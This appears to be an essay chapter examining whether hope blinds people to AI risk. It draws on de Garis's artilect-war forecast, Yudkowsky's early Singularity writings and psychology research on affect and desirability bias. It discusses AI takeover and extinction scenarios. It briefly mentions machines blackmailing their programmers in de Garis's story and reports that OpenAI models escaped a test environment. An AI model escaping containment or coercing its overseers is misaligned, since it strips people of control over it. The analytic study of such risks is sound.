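De Garis used "artilect" to mean something far beyond human genius. He set out his calculations in a short 2008 conference paper with the same title as his book, *The Artilect War*. He assumed that computer memory would go on shrinking until, by about 2020, it could store one bit on a single atom. An object that fits in the hand has about 10²⁴ atoms, and he expected each to switch 10¹⁵ times a second. That gives 10³⁹ switches a second, which he rounded up to 10⁴⁰. For the brain, he multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10⁴ connections and ten signals a second to get 10¹⁶. The handheld machine would therefore be 10²⁴ times as fast as the brain, and one the size of an asteroid would be 10³⁶ times as fast.

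These figures measure switching speed, not intelligence. De Garis acknowledged this in the same paper, writing that the best supercomputers already came close to the brain's rate but were far from intelligent by human standards. He was counting on molecule-sized robots to explore the brain and discover how to use that speed. Ordinary computer memory also did not reach one bit per atom by 2020. These problems weaken his forecast only slightly, because people would argue just as fiercely about a machine that was only ten times better than they are at science and strategy.

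He expected the argument to divide humanity into three camps:

- **Cosmists** want to build artilects. For them it is a scientist's religion, and stopping at the human level would be a tragedy on a cosmic scale.
- **Terrans** want to prevent it. An artilect might care as little about people as people care about mosquitoes, and the only way to be certain of avoiding that is never to build one.
- **Cyborgs** want to become artilects themselves, by adding machinery to their own brains.

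In 2001, de Garis called it naive to think that merging with machines would avoid the conflict, because this would work only if everybody changed at the same speed. He calculated that a grain of sugar could hold trillions of times the computing capacity of a human brain. If a mother added such a grain to her baby's brain, only about a trillionth of the child's capacity would go to human thoughts, and in his view she would in effect have killed her baby. He expected the Terrans to hate the cyborgs as much as the artilects, and to fear them more because they looked human.

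The example depends on how extensive the modification is. If Ruth, the programmer with the muscle disease, had an implant that only restored control of her legs, her neighbours would have no reason to think she had stopped being herself. De Garis's objection applies to people who go much further, and he conceded that some cyborgs would remain comparable to humans for a time. Such people might make the quarrel less bitter, or they might make it worse, as he believed, by leaving the Terrans unsure whom they were dealing with.

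### How household robots lead to a first strike

In the 2001 version, the trouble begins with popular products. Robots that clean, teach and chat get a little better every year, until the world economy depends on them. America and China can't stop either, since neither dares to let the other have cleverer soldier robots. The rest of the story goes like this:

1. As the gap between robots and people narrows, the public gets uneasy. Then something goes badly wrong. Perhaps a household robot poisons its owners, or a network of machines blackmails its programmers.
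2. The United Nations tries to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Some countries hold out for commercial reasons, but eventually they all agree.
3. Committed Cosmists go underground. A few hundred of them settle on an asteroid, posing as miners or as a religious order, and work on artilects and on weapons to protect themselves.
4. The Terrans find out. Each side can now threaten the other with destruction.

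In the 2008 paper, de Garis emphasized timing more. The Terrans can defeat other humans but not artilects, so they have to act before any exist. In his scenario, they seize a world government in a coup and start killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Cosmists have read the same arguments and are ready, and the war begins.

The Terrans reason like a country whose rival is getting stronger. If they have a 70% chance of winning today, a 40% chance in ten years and none after that, the best time to attack is now, but only if a war is coming anyway. For four years after 1945, only America had atomic bombs, and some Americans wanted to use this advantage against the Soviet Union before it disappeared. Their government declined, the Soviet Union got the bomb in 1949, and the two countries never fought each other directly. De Garis compared the standoff in his story with the nuclear one,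 but he didn't explain why it should end differently.

A first strike is also hard to justify by the Terrans' own standards. De Garis wrote that the chance of artilects exterminating humanity "may be remote". If it were 10%, the expected loss among eight billion people would be 800 million, and someone who counted only lives could justify killing five million Cosmists to prevent it. But de Garis predicted that the strike would start a war that killed billions. If four billion died, the strike would kill more people than it could be expected to save unless the chance of extermination was above 50%. Someone who gives great weight to future generations might still strike at lower odds. Even then, the strike would not bring lasting safety, because de Garis expected a new Cosmist underground to form a few decades after each defeat, until the Cosmists won.

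The Terrans in de Garis's forecast refuse to accept any risk from the machines but accept an enormous risk from the war. Real governments sometimes behave this way, but the forecast requires the Terrans to do so knowing that the other side is armed and ready.

### "Gigadeath"

De Garis called the result "gigadeath", meaning billions of dead. He reached this estimate by extending a graph of deaths in major wars to the end of this century. The graph in the 2008 paper shows three past wars. He gave no population figures, so the ones in this table are rough modern estimates.

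| War | Deaths on his graph | World population | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.1% |
| First World War | 20 million | 1.8 billion | 1.1% |
| Second World War | 50–100 million | 2.3 billion | 2–4% |

Between 1815 and 1945, the death toll of major wars rose by a factor of 50 to 100. If it keeps multiplying at the same rate, a major war in 2090 will kill between 4 billion and 17 billion people. De Garis's figures therefore support his prediction of billions of deaths, but the upper estimate is more than the number of people likely to be alive then.

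With so few data points, small choices change the forecast greatly. If deaths rise by equal amounts instead of equal multiples, the war in 2090 kills between 105 million and 210 million people. A curve through only the two world wars gives anywhere from 7 billion to nearly 570 billion deaths. The starting figure is also doubtful, since common estimates for the Napoleonic Wars, including civilians, run to several million. Starting from four million lowers the forecast to between 0.8 and 3.6 billion.

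The trend remains when deaths are counted per head. The share of humanity killed rose by a factor of about 22 to 43, more slowly than the number killed, but if that rise continued until 2090, the war would kill between two-thirds of humanity and almost three times everybody alive. A share can't pass 100%, so the curve has to flatten, and three wars are too few to show where. The graph also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in China between 1850 and 1864 that killed some 20 million people, about 1.6% of the world's population. That was a larger share than in the First World War half a century later, so the climb is no longer steady once the rebellion is included.

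He was no more careful with other totals. In 2001 he put the number of people killed for political reasons in the twentieth century at about 200 million, and in 2008 he put it at about 300 million.

Existing nuclear weapons are a better argument for billions of dead than a graph, and de Garis mentioned the possibility of a nuclear war on that scale in the 1990 essay. Both bear on how large a war could be, but neither is evidence that people will fight over artilects. De Garis nevertheless called the war "almost inevitable" before 2100, in a statement copied into *Artilects & stuff*, a 1999 message to an online discussion list.

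### Would neither side give way?

De Garis's main evidence for a bitter split came from his own lectures, where he asked audiences whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they would wipe it out. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but usually between 40% and 60% did.

People who go to lectures on godlike machines are not a representative sample of humanity, and raising a hand requires no commitment. The vote also means less than de Garis thought because, as he noticed himself, most people were "highly ambivalent". A hall of people who each lean slightly one way can split as evenly as a hall of fanatics, but only the fanatics will go to war. He also guessed in 2001 that most people would become Terrans once they were frightened, and in that case the sides wouldn't be even.

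In the same book he described eight ways humanity might avoid catastrophe. The Terrans might wipe out the Cosmists early, or Cosmism might die out after some alarming experiments. Everybody might become a cyborg. The artilects might grow up peacefully on Earth and then leave. In the other four, the Cosmists escape into deep space, where they die, or where their artilects move away, destroy one another, or meet even greater machines that take humanity's side. He thought it plausible that the artilects would leave, and wrote that one such case "might just be" what happens. But he argued that no Terran leader would risk the species' survival on that possibility.

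The list doesn't include a limit that both sides accept and inspect. De Garis had reasons to doubt that such a limit would last. He described a "creeping Cosmism", in which every company and army wants its computers to be a little cleverer, so there is never an obvious moment to stop. He also thought that a few hundred determined people might break a ban, and that if artilects could be built in a basement, governments could hardly find the builders without becoming police states.

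Much therefore depends on how large a facility is needed to build the machines. Nuclear weapons programmes are hard to hide, partly because making the fuel takes large plants. Today's strongest AI systems are built in enormous data centres, which are easier to find than a basement, though this could change as methods improve. If a ban can be enforced at that scale, its opponents would remain a political minority rather than become an army. If it can't, de Garis's scenario becomes more likely, but it would involve a small conspiracy and wouldn't require humanity to divide in half.

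He also made a hopeful forecast that conflicts with his prediction of an artilect war. In the book's glossary he described "Globa", a future world state with its own court and armed force, which would end major wars. He called this techno-optimism, in contrast to the techno-pessimism of the artilect war. In a 2008 paper he thought a global government was likely by the middle of the century, but its only role there is to be taken over by the Terrans.

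### "Publicly I'm Terran"

In the 2001 book, de Garis wrote "So publicly I'm Terran" but said that he was privately a Cosmist. He had presented both cases for about ten years without choosing, until friends called him a hypocrite for asking humanity to make a choice that he was avoiding himself. He then decided that he was a Cosmist at heart. He called his state of mind "schizophrenic", meaning torn in two.

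De Garis's hope was religious in its intensity. He felt "a hypnotic pull" from the thought of machines that live forever, explore the universe and think things no human could imagine. To explain it, he told a story about an alien who visits Earth three billion years ago and alters the bacteria so that they can never develop into larger creatures, which means there will never be a Beethoven. He said that the rise of larger creatures was bad for countless bacteria, and that the rise of artilects might be bad for billions of people, but that nobody knows what the artilects' equivalent of the Ninth Symphony would be.

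The story is persuasive because the reader already loves music and has no feelings about bacteria. But people are in the bacteria's position, and unlike bacteria they have plans and children and can object. De Garis also said that humans are too stupid to recognise what artilects might achieve, which makes it hard to see how he knew that losing those achievements would be a tragedy. Good had worried that a world of machines might contain nobody to enjoy it. De Garis expected that copying nature closely enough would produce conscious machines, so he may have thought this worry was settled.

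De Garis still wrote that human extinction would be the worst calamity in history, because there would be no more history. Mass murder was also personal for him, because the Nazis had gassed his second wife's mother at Auschwitz. He wanted people to remember him as the father of the artificial brain and was horrified that they might remember him as the "father of gigadeath".

Why, then, did he carry on? He gave several reasons:

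- It was too early to stop. Near-human machines were decades away, and until then robots would free people from boring, dirty and dangerous work.
- Other people would do it anyway. He thought only a police state could end the research.
- Builders see the danger before the public does, so they have a duty to raise the alarm. Too many of the physicists who made the atomic bomb had their doubts after it fell, he wrote, and he wanted to have his beforehand.
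- He wanted artilects to exist.

De Garis could have left the field and still given the same warnings, perhaps with more authority, and he admitted that part of him thought there would be no problem if all the builders stopped. The claim that others would build artilects anyway is a better defense of his work, as it is for Vinge and Moravec, but it fits poorly with his view of himself as a pioneer. He said that he had launched the field of evolvable hardware and invented evolutionary engineering, which he believed would be essential to building artilects. If his contributions were that important, he could have slowed progress toward artilects by leaving.

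The argument that it was too early depends on his dates, which moved later. In 1990 he put the time frame at 20 to 50 years, or about 2010 to 2040. In 2001 he doubted that machines would reach human level within 50 years, although he also suggested that the first interestingly intelligent ones might come soon after 2030. A later date made it easier for him to go on working, but twelve years of trying to build brains may also have taught him that it was harder than he had thought, which would explain the change equally well. He was also glad that he would die "peacefully in my bed" before a war that he expected to kill his grandchildren.

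He also asked himself whether he would continue if he were certain that his work would lead to billions of deaths. He answered that the cold Cosmist side of him would push ahead, but his human side found the idea "totally repulsive". He concluded that he would have to learn to live with the dilemma, and he kept building. By 2008 he was in Xiamen, China, directing a three-million-yuan project (about $400,000 at the time) to join 15,000 evolved networks into one brain.

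De Garis was hopeful, but he saw the danger and did not play it down. His hope shows in what he declined to do, and it may also have affected where he placed the danger. In his book, he writes far more about the war over artilects than about what artilects might do to people, and in that war the Terrans, who want to stop artilects from being built, may well fire first.

### Critics, and the split in 2026

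De Garis published some of the criticism he received. One correspondent forwarded an item that called him a "bona fide technoquack", and pointed out that he was helping to bring about the robot-administered death he warned of while looking for a Hollywood agent. The last part was true, since he had helped to found a small film company, Artilect Productions, because he thought few people would read the book. Another reader worried that horror stories would lead to a ban on his research. De Garis replied that he would "tone down a bit - perhaps" if public opinion turned too hostile, and this willingness to soften his warning to protect his research weakens it.

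Others objected to the forecast itself. *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (Finney, 1997), a mailing-list post about de Garis's Wired interview, noted how close his forecast was to Moravec's, in which machines in space leave Earth alone for a while. The roboticist Kevin Warwick spoke of a "hellish nightmare", according to the page *Hugo de Garis* on Transhumanism Wiki, a fan site, though he may have meant the future and not the quality of the prediction. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to people merging with machines, argued the optimistic side against de Garis in a BBC programme.

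De Garis has since become more open to merging. Lifeboat Foundation's *Hugo de Garis*, an undated note on an interview, sums up his advice to people who want to stay relevant as "merge with the machines". He could recommend this to individuals and still think it won't prevent a war.

In June 2026 de Garis talked for ninety minutes with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control superintelligent AI. According to the summary in Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, he is still torn. He treats current AI systems almost as intellectual companions but doubts that people can keep control of machines that improve themselves. The summary says that whether to build artilects "may become" the defining question of the century, so the great split apparently still lies ahead.

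Parts of the conflict de Garis predicted are visible today. Larry Page's talk of "speciesism" and Richard Sutton's remark that people should not resist succession are Cosmist opinions, and campaigners such as PauseAI hold something like the Terran view. De Garis also doubted that the first serious incident would happen in people's homes, because companies had too much to lose by selling household machines before fully testing them. The OpenAI models that escaped this summer escaped from a test environment, which is consistent with his view, though he found it hard to predict what form the incident would take. But no government has put a ceiling on machine intelligence, and some of the people calling for a slower pace this year run the companies that build the machines, which makes them more like de Garis himself than like the Cosmists or the Terrans.

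His 2001 forecast also depended on the "climbing time", which he defined as the period from the first signs of real intelligence in machines to the point where it shoots upwards. If that took less than about five years, he thought people would have no time to form camps, and there would be no artilect war. He expected the climb to start no earlier than 2030, after nanotechnology had revealed how the brain works, and to last at least ten years. Machines already converse fluently without that knowledge of the brain. If the climb has already begun and turns out to be short, his war between humans may never happen. He thought humans and artilects might fight a war instead, which humans would have no chance of winning.

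## Eliezer Yudkowsky's early essays: hope that hid the danger, by his own account

De Garis lay awake worrying about the machines he was trying to build, but Eliezer Yudkowsky says he did not worry when he began writing about the Singularity in 1996, because he did not see that humanity might not survive. He blames his hopes for this, and if he is right, he is a clear example of what the complacency claim describes.

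### "As fast as possible"

As a boy, Yudkowsky wanted to upload his mind to a computer, walk through the worlds of his favourite novels, build his own planet and live without pain or death. Then he came across the idea of the Singularity in a library book of Vinge's stories. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled thinking that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

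A few months later he published "Staring into the Singularity". He announced it to a mailing list that November in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), saying the essay would show how incomprehensible minds smarter than humans would be and why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity. It also offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was to get to the Singularity "as fast as possible".

The essay is less reliable evidence of what he thought in 1996 than the announcement and the 1998 post, because he kept revising it. *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky, 2001) dates from May 2001, when his views had already begun to change.

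In the 1998 post he admitted that his early vision had been "suspiciously malleable to my own desires". He had felt sure that "the Powers will be ethical", using Vinge's name for superhuman minds, and had concluded that he would survive and become one of them. This was a double standard, because he was telling readers that nobody could understand such minds while feeling certain that they had morals that favoured the outcome he wanted.

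### Why the machine would need no special care

Yudkowsky reconstructed his old reasoning in a series of essays that he published in September 2008. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he sets out the argument that satisfied him in 1997:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, no action is better than any other, so that possibility gives no reason for or against building a superintelligence.
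3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, even though they don't know what it is.
4. Humans are still arguing about the answer, so finding it probably takes a superintelligence.
5. If the superintelligence then wiped out humanity, either that would be the right thing to do or nothing would be right, and so nothing would be wrong either.

The second step works. If there is a 40% chance that nothing matters, building the machine and not building it are equally good in that 40% of cases, so the decision depends entirely on the other 60%.

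The fifth step leaves out the case in which something is right and the machine knows what it is but does something else. Yudkowsky says he had assumed, without noticing, that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. Yet a swindler can know that he is ruining a widow and still take her money. If the machine had only an even chance of caring about what was right, there would be a 30% chance of a real catastrophe, which his argument had ruled out.

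His writing at the time confirms that he thought this way. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and that a mind able to redesign itself would drop arbitrary goals and keep the rational ones. He gave an 85% chance that this became certain at some level of intelligence, at least for machines that humans could design. He thought goals programmed by humans were very unlikely to last, and warned that the attempt was "incredibly dangerous and must not be tried". Under his theory, Good's precaution of giving machines the aim of serving people was a hazard.

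### A new fear and the same plan

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky describes how his optimism first weakened. At nine he had read *A Step Farther Out*, the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle's reply to predictions of famine and exhausted resources. He came to see history as a long fight between the scientists who had made people richer and the opponents of vaccines, anaesthetics and steam engines. When somebody said technology had risks as well as benefits, he assumed they wanted either easy applause or a ban on the technology.

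In 2008 he still thought there was a good reason for that reaction. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in America prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. But this record covers only mistakes that humanity survives. After thalidomide injured thousands of children, governments could tighten their rules, whereas nobody would be left to learn from human extinction.

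In 1997 or 1998 Yudkowsky joined a debate about molecular nanotechnology, a proposed technology for building machines atom by atom. Other enthusiasts said that defending against it would be easy, perhaps with walls of diamond. He answered that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon and that attack had beaten defence since 1945. While arguing this, he noticed for the first time that all intelligent life from Earth was at risk. He remembers telling himself that he must have been too attached to the benefits he expected, and must have "flinched away from the thought of human extinction". This admission is better evidence for the complacency claim than an essay's failure to mention the danger.

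The discovery did not change his plan to build AI as quickly as possible. He had wanted to do so for its benefits, and he now wanted to do so in order that AI would arrive before nanotechnology.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) aimed to have a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He wanted his supporters to resist AI regulation, or evade it if it passed, and thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or China. In a mailing-list post, *Re: purpose of AIs* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he wrote that AI should end human history "before it gets ugly". He did not know what would follow, but thought this was probably better than waiting for people to blow themselves up.

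The plan also defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system. By that definition, the Singularity would not have failed if a machine killed every human being, because the machine would still exist. Yudkowsky did add that billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure".

### What he already knew in 1998

Yudkowsky wrote about the dangers of both nanotechnology and AI in the late 1990s, though *Raised in Technophilia* alone could give the impression that he recognised only the first. In *Singularity Analysis* he said that humanity's fate depended on whether superintelligent machines needed atoms, whether they valued humans, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed atoms and did not value humans, he wrote, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question and said he didn't have "the vaguest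 idea" of the answers. He also withdrew his promise that the Powers would be ethical, because he had not known what "ethical" meant, and the ultimate good might involve using people for spare atoms.

By September 1998, Yudkowsky had noticed the danger and stopped telling himself that it was small, but he was still not cautious in how he judged extinction or in how he acted. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* he asked whether it was so horrible if humanity "dies giving birth to something greater", a thought that also consoled Moravec. Yudkowsky added that some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction, so there was no point in putting the choice off. But delay can still make sense, just as a patient who will someday need a dangerous operation has good reason to wait if surgeons are getting better at it.

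He added that his dedication to the Singularity hardly changed when the probabilities of several unknowns, including whether machines would upgrade people or kill them, varied between 0% and 90%. If a 90% chance of death leads to the same action as no chance at all, estimating the danger is useless. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he similarly suggested that someone who expected only an end to poverty and hunger should direct his efforts in about the same way as someone expecting godlike minds.

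Yudkowsky wrote that he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, everyone he loved and the whole human race. He had given up his personal reward but kept his commitment to the Singularity, so his indifference did not come from the kind of hope Ruth has for her cure.

Yudkowsky thought a good philosophy contradicted a person's wishes, so he took his readiness to face the worst as a sign that he was no longer fooling himself. He had adopted the plan, though, when he believed the Powers would look after him. When he gave up that belief, he should have reconsidered the plan, but he used his new toughness to defend it instead.

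### How far to trust the convert

Yudkowsky may have exaggerated his early errors. He was writing in 2008 to teach readers how to reason, using his former self as the example, and a bigger mistake makes a better lesson. He also wrote from memory, which he said he did not fully trust, and he said that rereading his old work would be "too much pain".

His two accounts do not quite fit together. In *Raised in Technophilia* he says he had never considered that humanity's survival might be at risk until the nanotechnology debate, in 1997 or 1998. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he describes already having an answer in 1997 for people who said that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Perhaps the debate came first and he formed his answer a few months later, or perhaps he had already heard the objection and dismissed it, which is a different failure from not seeing the danger.

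Yudkowsky's 1998 post supports his account better than anything he wrote later. In it he admitted that his desires had shaped his beliefs, and he still wanted to hurry the Singularity at the time, so he was not trying to discredit the plan. But the post also shows his habit of describing his past self this way. In 1998 he said he had been a captive of his wishes in 1996, and in 2008 he said much the same about himself in 1998.

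Even if he did miss the danger, hope may not have been the main reason. In 2008 Yudkowsky offered several others:

- He held his own position to a lower standard than other people's. He asked whether he was allowed to believe what he liked, and whether he was forced to believe what he disliked.
- He despised the people who called for caution, and any doubt felt like joining them.
- He overvalued intelligence. In another of the essays collected on the website Read the Sequences, he recalls that his parents always told him experience mattered more, which persuaded him for years of the opposite.

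He called the first of these more basic than his love of technology, which he said could not have misled him if he had been rigorous. But people often lower their standards when they want something to be true, an effect psychologists look for when they study desirability bias. So the first reason is compatible with the complacency claim, and may explain how his hope misled him. The other two are real alternatives, because someone who hated the critics of technology, or who thought intelligence was the highest virtue, could have trusted a superintelligence without hoping for much from it.

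After 1998, Yudkowsky also argued for haste out of fear of a nanotechnological war. As with Good and the Cold War, fear of one catastrophe could justify risking another, but only for someone who had compared the two dangers. He had said the odds hardly mattered to him, so this defence only partly works.

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how much weight Yudkowsky's forecasts deserve and points to overconfident predictions from different stages of his career. Its writer later said he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky or defended it better. If Yudkowsky was overconfident in both his hopeful and his fearful years, hope would explain which mistake he made in 1996, but not why he was so sure of it.

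### The hope that stayed

By 2001 Yudkowsky no longer assumed that a superintelligence would be good. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he asked whether such a mind would be "helpful or hostile" and tried to design a helpful one. This required him to think in detail about a machine's goals, which his 1997 argument had made seem unnecessary.

Yudkowsky dated the full change to late 2002. In his account, quoted by readers who discussed *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he realised that he had avoided revising his plans for six years and that he had to stop and say, "I'm not ready." He also understood that a person could do everything he was supposed to do and nature could still kill him.

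Yudkowsky kept hoping. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, from January 2002, he considered whether people who lived forever would get bored, or would have to alter their minds until they could enjoy carving table legs for a thousand years. He argued that they could have real fun. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he was still working out what a benevolent superintelligence should aim for.

Yudkowsky grew more cautious while he was still hopeful, which counts against the idea that strong hope must make a person careless. He had changed his mind about where a machine's goodness comes from. Suppose a good Singularity is worth 100 points and extinction is worth nothing. If every superintelligence turns out good, a ten-year delay only loses ten years of the benefits. If a hasty design has a 10% chance of turning out good and a careful one has a 50% chance, the delay gains 40 points in expectation,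 and more for someone who hopes for more.

Hope may still have delayed Yudkowsky's change of mind. By September 1998 he had all the facts he needed to slow down, but he took about four more years to do it. The belief that let him hurry also led him to expect everything he wanted without doing anything extra.

His view of competition also changed. In the 2008 discussion the AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that if Yudkowsky insisted on solving the safety problem first, someone less careful would probably finish before him. Yudkowsky replied that a researcher who kept watching his rivals and the clock would never see what the problem required. Ten years earlier he had used a race against nanotechnology to justify speed, an argument he found just when he needed a new reason for an old plan. Another commenter, Carl Shulman, allowed that race arguments can be correct,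 but said they go wrong when people use them "in a biased fashion".

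## What studies find about hope and perceived risk

Yudkowsky believes his hopes kept him from seeing a danger, but a single case doesn't establish how common this is. Psychologists have looked for the same effect in more ordinary situations, such as when students rate nuclear power or volunteers draw cards for prizes. These experiments involve small stakes or familiar technologies, so they are only indirect evidence of how people judge the risks of superintelligence.

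### One feeling for both risk and benefit

Very useful activities may be safe or dangerous, but governments tend to ban activities that are both useless and dangerous. Among the activities that remain, the more useful ones should therefore be slightly riskier on average. People tend to think the more useful ones are safer. They rate vaccines and X-rays as very useful and fairly safe, and smoking and food additives as dangerous and not much use. In 1994 the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity rated its risks as low and its benefits as high, while people who disliked it did the opposite. This suggested that people base both ratings on one overall feeling, a shortcut that psychologists call the affect heuristic.

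The same pattern could also arise without any feeling, if a person thinking carefully subtracted the benefits from the risks and reported the difference. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tried to rule this out with two experiments in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*.

In the first study, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a clock running down on the screen. The pattern was stronger among the hurried students, though time pressure should have weakened it if it came from careful subtraction. The average correlation between an item's perceived risk and its perceived benefit was −0.37 for the hurried students and −0.12 for the others. A correlation of −1 would mean that the ratings always moved in opposite directions, and 0 that they were unrelated.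 For alcoholic drinks, the figures were −0.71 and +0.07.

The experiment was small, and the result was weaker when the researchers calculated a correlation within each student's own ratings (−0.45 against −0.33). The unhurried students are the better guide to the complacency claim. When people had time to think, those who saw more benefit in something saw barely any less risk in it. Good and de Garis thought about intelligent machines for decades, although someone who thinks that long also has time to find reasons for what he already feels.

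The second experiment took place at the University of Oregon. The paper reports 213 students, though its group sizes add up to 219. The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. Some students read, for example, that nuclear power had a good safety record and that federal inspectors worked at every plant. On a ten-point scale, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not discussed benefits.

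Many students did not react this way. The texts shifted the rating they were meant to shift in only half of the 657 attempts. In 45% of those cases the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts, and in 23% it moved the opposite way. Both ratings moved as predicted in fewer than a quarter of all attempts.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) is a preregistered repeat of the second experiment with 1,552 people in America and Britain. The table shows the average change in people's ratings of whichever quality, risk or benefit, the text they read did not discuss.

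| What the text described | Change in the other rating (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit fell by 1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit rose by 0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk fell by 0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk hardly changed (−0.14) |

The third result is the closest to the complacency claim. People who read only about a technology's benefits came to see it as a little less risky. But reading about high risk lowered perceived benefits by more, so the same process would also make frightened people discount the cures that AI might bring.

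Efendic and colleagues point out that neither the original experiment nor theirs shows that feelings cause the effect. People may simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good". Some may also have reasonably inferred that nuclear power had probably not caused many disasters, because the text on its benefits mentioned that it already produced a substantial share of America's electricity. Nobody has experience with superintelligent machines, so the same inference about them would be a mistake.

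### Does wanting an outcome make it seem likelier?

Expecting a benefit is different from wanting it. Ruth could long for a cure that she thinks AI is unlikely to find, while a healthy colleague could expect AI to find it without caring much. Research on desirability bias is about wanting a benefit.

Before the American presidential election of 1932, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win, and 73% of Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, explain why such figures are weak evidence that wanting an outcome makes people expect it. Voters who hear good things about a candidate may come both to like him and to expect him to win, and others may come to support whoever seems to be ahead. Krizan and Windschitl therefore reviewed only experiments in which the researchers controlled which outcome was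 desirable and the participants could not influence the result. They found 17 reports of such experiments.

Most of these experiments were games of chance. Participants learned what proportion of a pack was picture cards and whether drawing one would win or lose a prize, then predicted the draw. In the first such study, from 1951, children drew from packs in which one card in ten was a picture. Almost half expected a picture when it would win a point, and none did when it would lose one. The effect was smaller in adults. Across 12 samples with 841 people, the odds of predicting a card were 2.26 times as high when people wanted it. If 40% predicted an unwelcome card, about 60% would predict it when it was welcome.

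The bias practically disappeared when researchers asked for a probability or a level of confidence instead of a prediction. Across nine samples with 286 people, the average effect was 0.01 standard deviations. A likely reason is that people who know half the cards are pictures will put the chance of drawing one at 50% regardless of which card they want, but when they have to name the next card, they have nothing better to go on than their wishes. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues call this biased guessing, and their five experiments in *The desirability bias in predictions* (2010) supported it.

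Wishes influence outright predictions most, such as a writer's claim that the machines will be kind. Asking the writer for a probability instead might reduce that influence, though perhaps less than it does in studies using cards, because nobody can calculate the odds of kind machines the way they can calculate the odds of drawing a particular card.

Krizan and Windschitl found only seven experiments on more realistic events, of which five, with 409 people, gave enough information to calculate an average effect. It was 0.20 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention. If people's estimates of the chance of extinction had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an effect of that size would move an estimate by three points, for example from 10% to 7%.

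The results behind this average varied widely between experiments. In two of them, the researcher put people into arbitrary teams for a darts contest, and each team rated its own chances 3 to 10 points higher than the other team rated them. In another, people stood to win $15 if a particular competitor did better at estimating numbers of dots. Their hopes affected their estimates of that competitor's chances only if they had first learned who won the opening round, which suggests that hope works partly by making people read too much into favourable evidence. The debate about AI includes plenty of evidence that people can read either way.

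In one study, hope also made people too pessimistic. Volunteers in a trivia contest earned more if their teammate won. They were overconfident about him in easy categories such as fast-food chains, but too pessimistic in hard ones such as baroque music. Perhaps they focused on how little their teammate knew and forgot that his opponent knew just as little. Similarly, someone who badly wants AI to go well may think so much about the difficulties that he overestimates the danger.

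Krizan and Windschitl concluded that the evidence for the bias was surprisingly thin. Four years later, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) described the question as controversial, but their study strengthened the case for the bias. They followed people's predictions about their favourite sports teams through a season, rewarding accuracy and giving extensive feedback. According to the abstract, as quoted on the blog Bakadesuyo, the optimism was as strong after four months as after four weeks. *Not by desire alone*, a later paper on the causes of the bias, lists this among the results that eased doubts about the bias, along with an experiment that randomly assigned which outcome people wanted. Rewards as large as $50 for accuracy did not remove the effect.

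The experiments may understate how much hope biases forecasts about human extinction. Krizan and Windschitl argue that people restrain their hopes when they know someone will check their forecasts, because they do not want to be wrong or disappointed. A sports fan learns the result within days, but if someone wrongly forecasts that humanity will survive, nobody will be left to point out the mistake. None of the experiments tested whether this makes the bias stronger.

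Control over the outcome also matters. A runner who wants to win will train harder, so she is right to expect a better result than if she did not care. The review left out such cases. Someone who builds AI and hopes it will be safe has some influence over whether it is, so his low estimate of the danger could be reasonable if he does the work needed to make the danger low. The estimate would be biased if he treated hope as a substitute for that work.

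*Behaving Optimistically* describes five studies in which researchers varied how desirable an uncertain outcome was, then measured how people prepared for it. The main conclusion is that desirability can bias these preparations. This is the closest laboratory result to the last of the four links, acting on a danger, but the participants were preparing for events they could not influence.

### Researchers who expect both good and harm

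The largest recent source of evidence about AI is the latest survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. The group ran the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained in the analysis.

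One question asked researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% were at least 10% and 26% were at least 25%.

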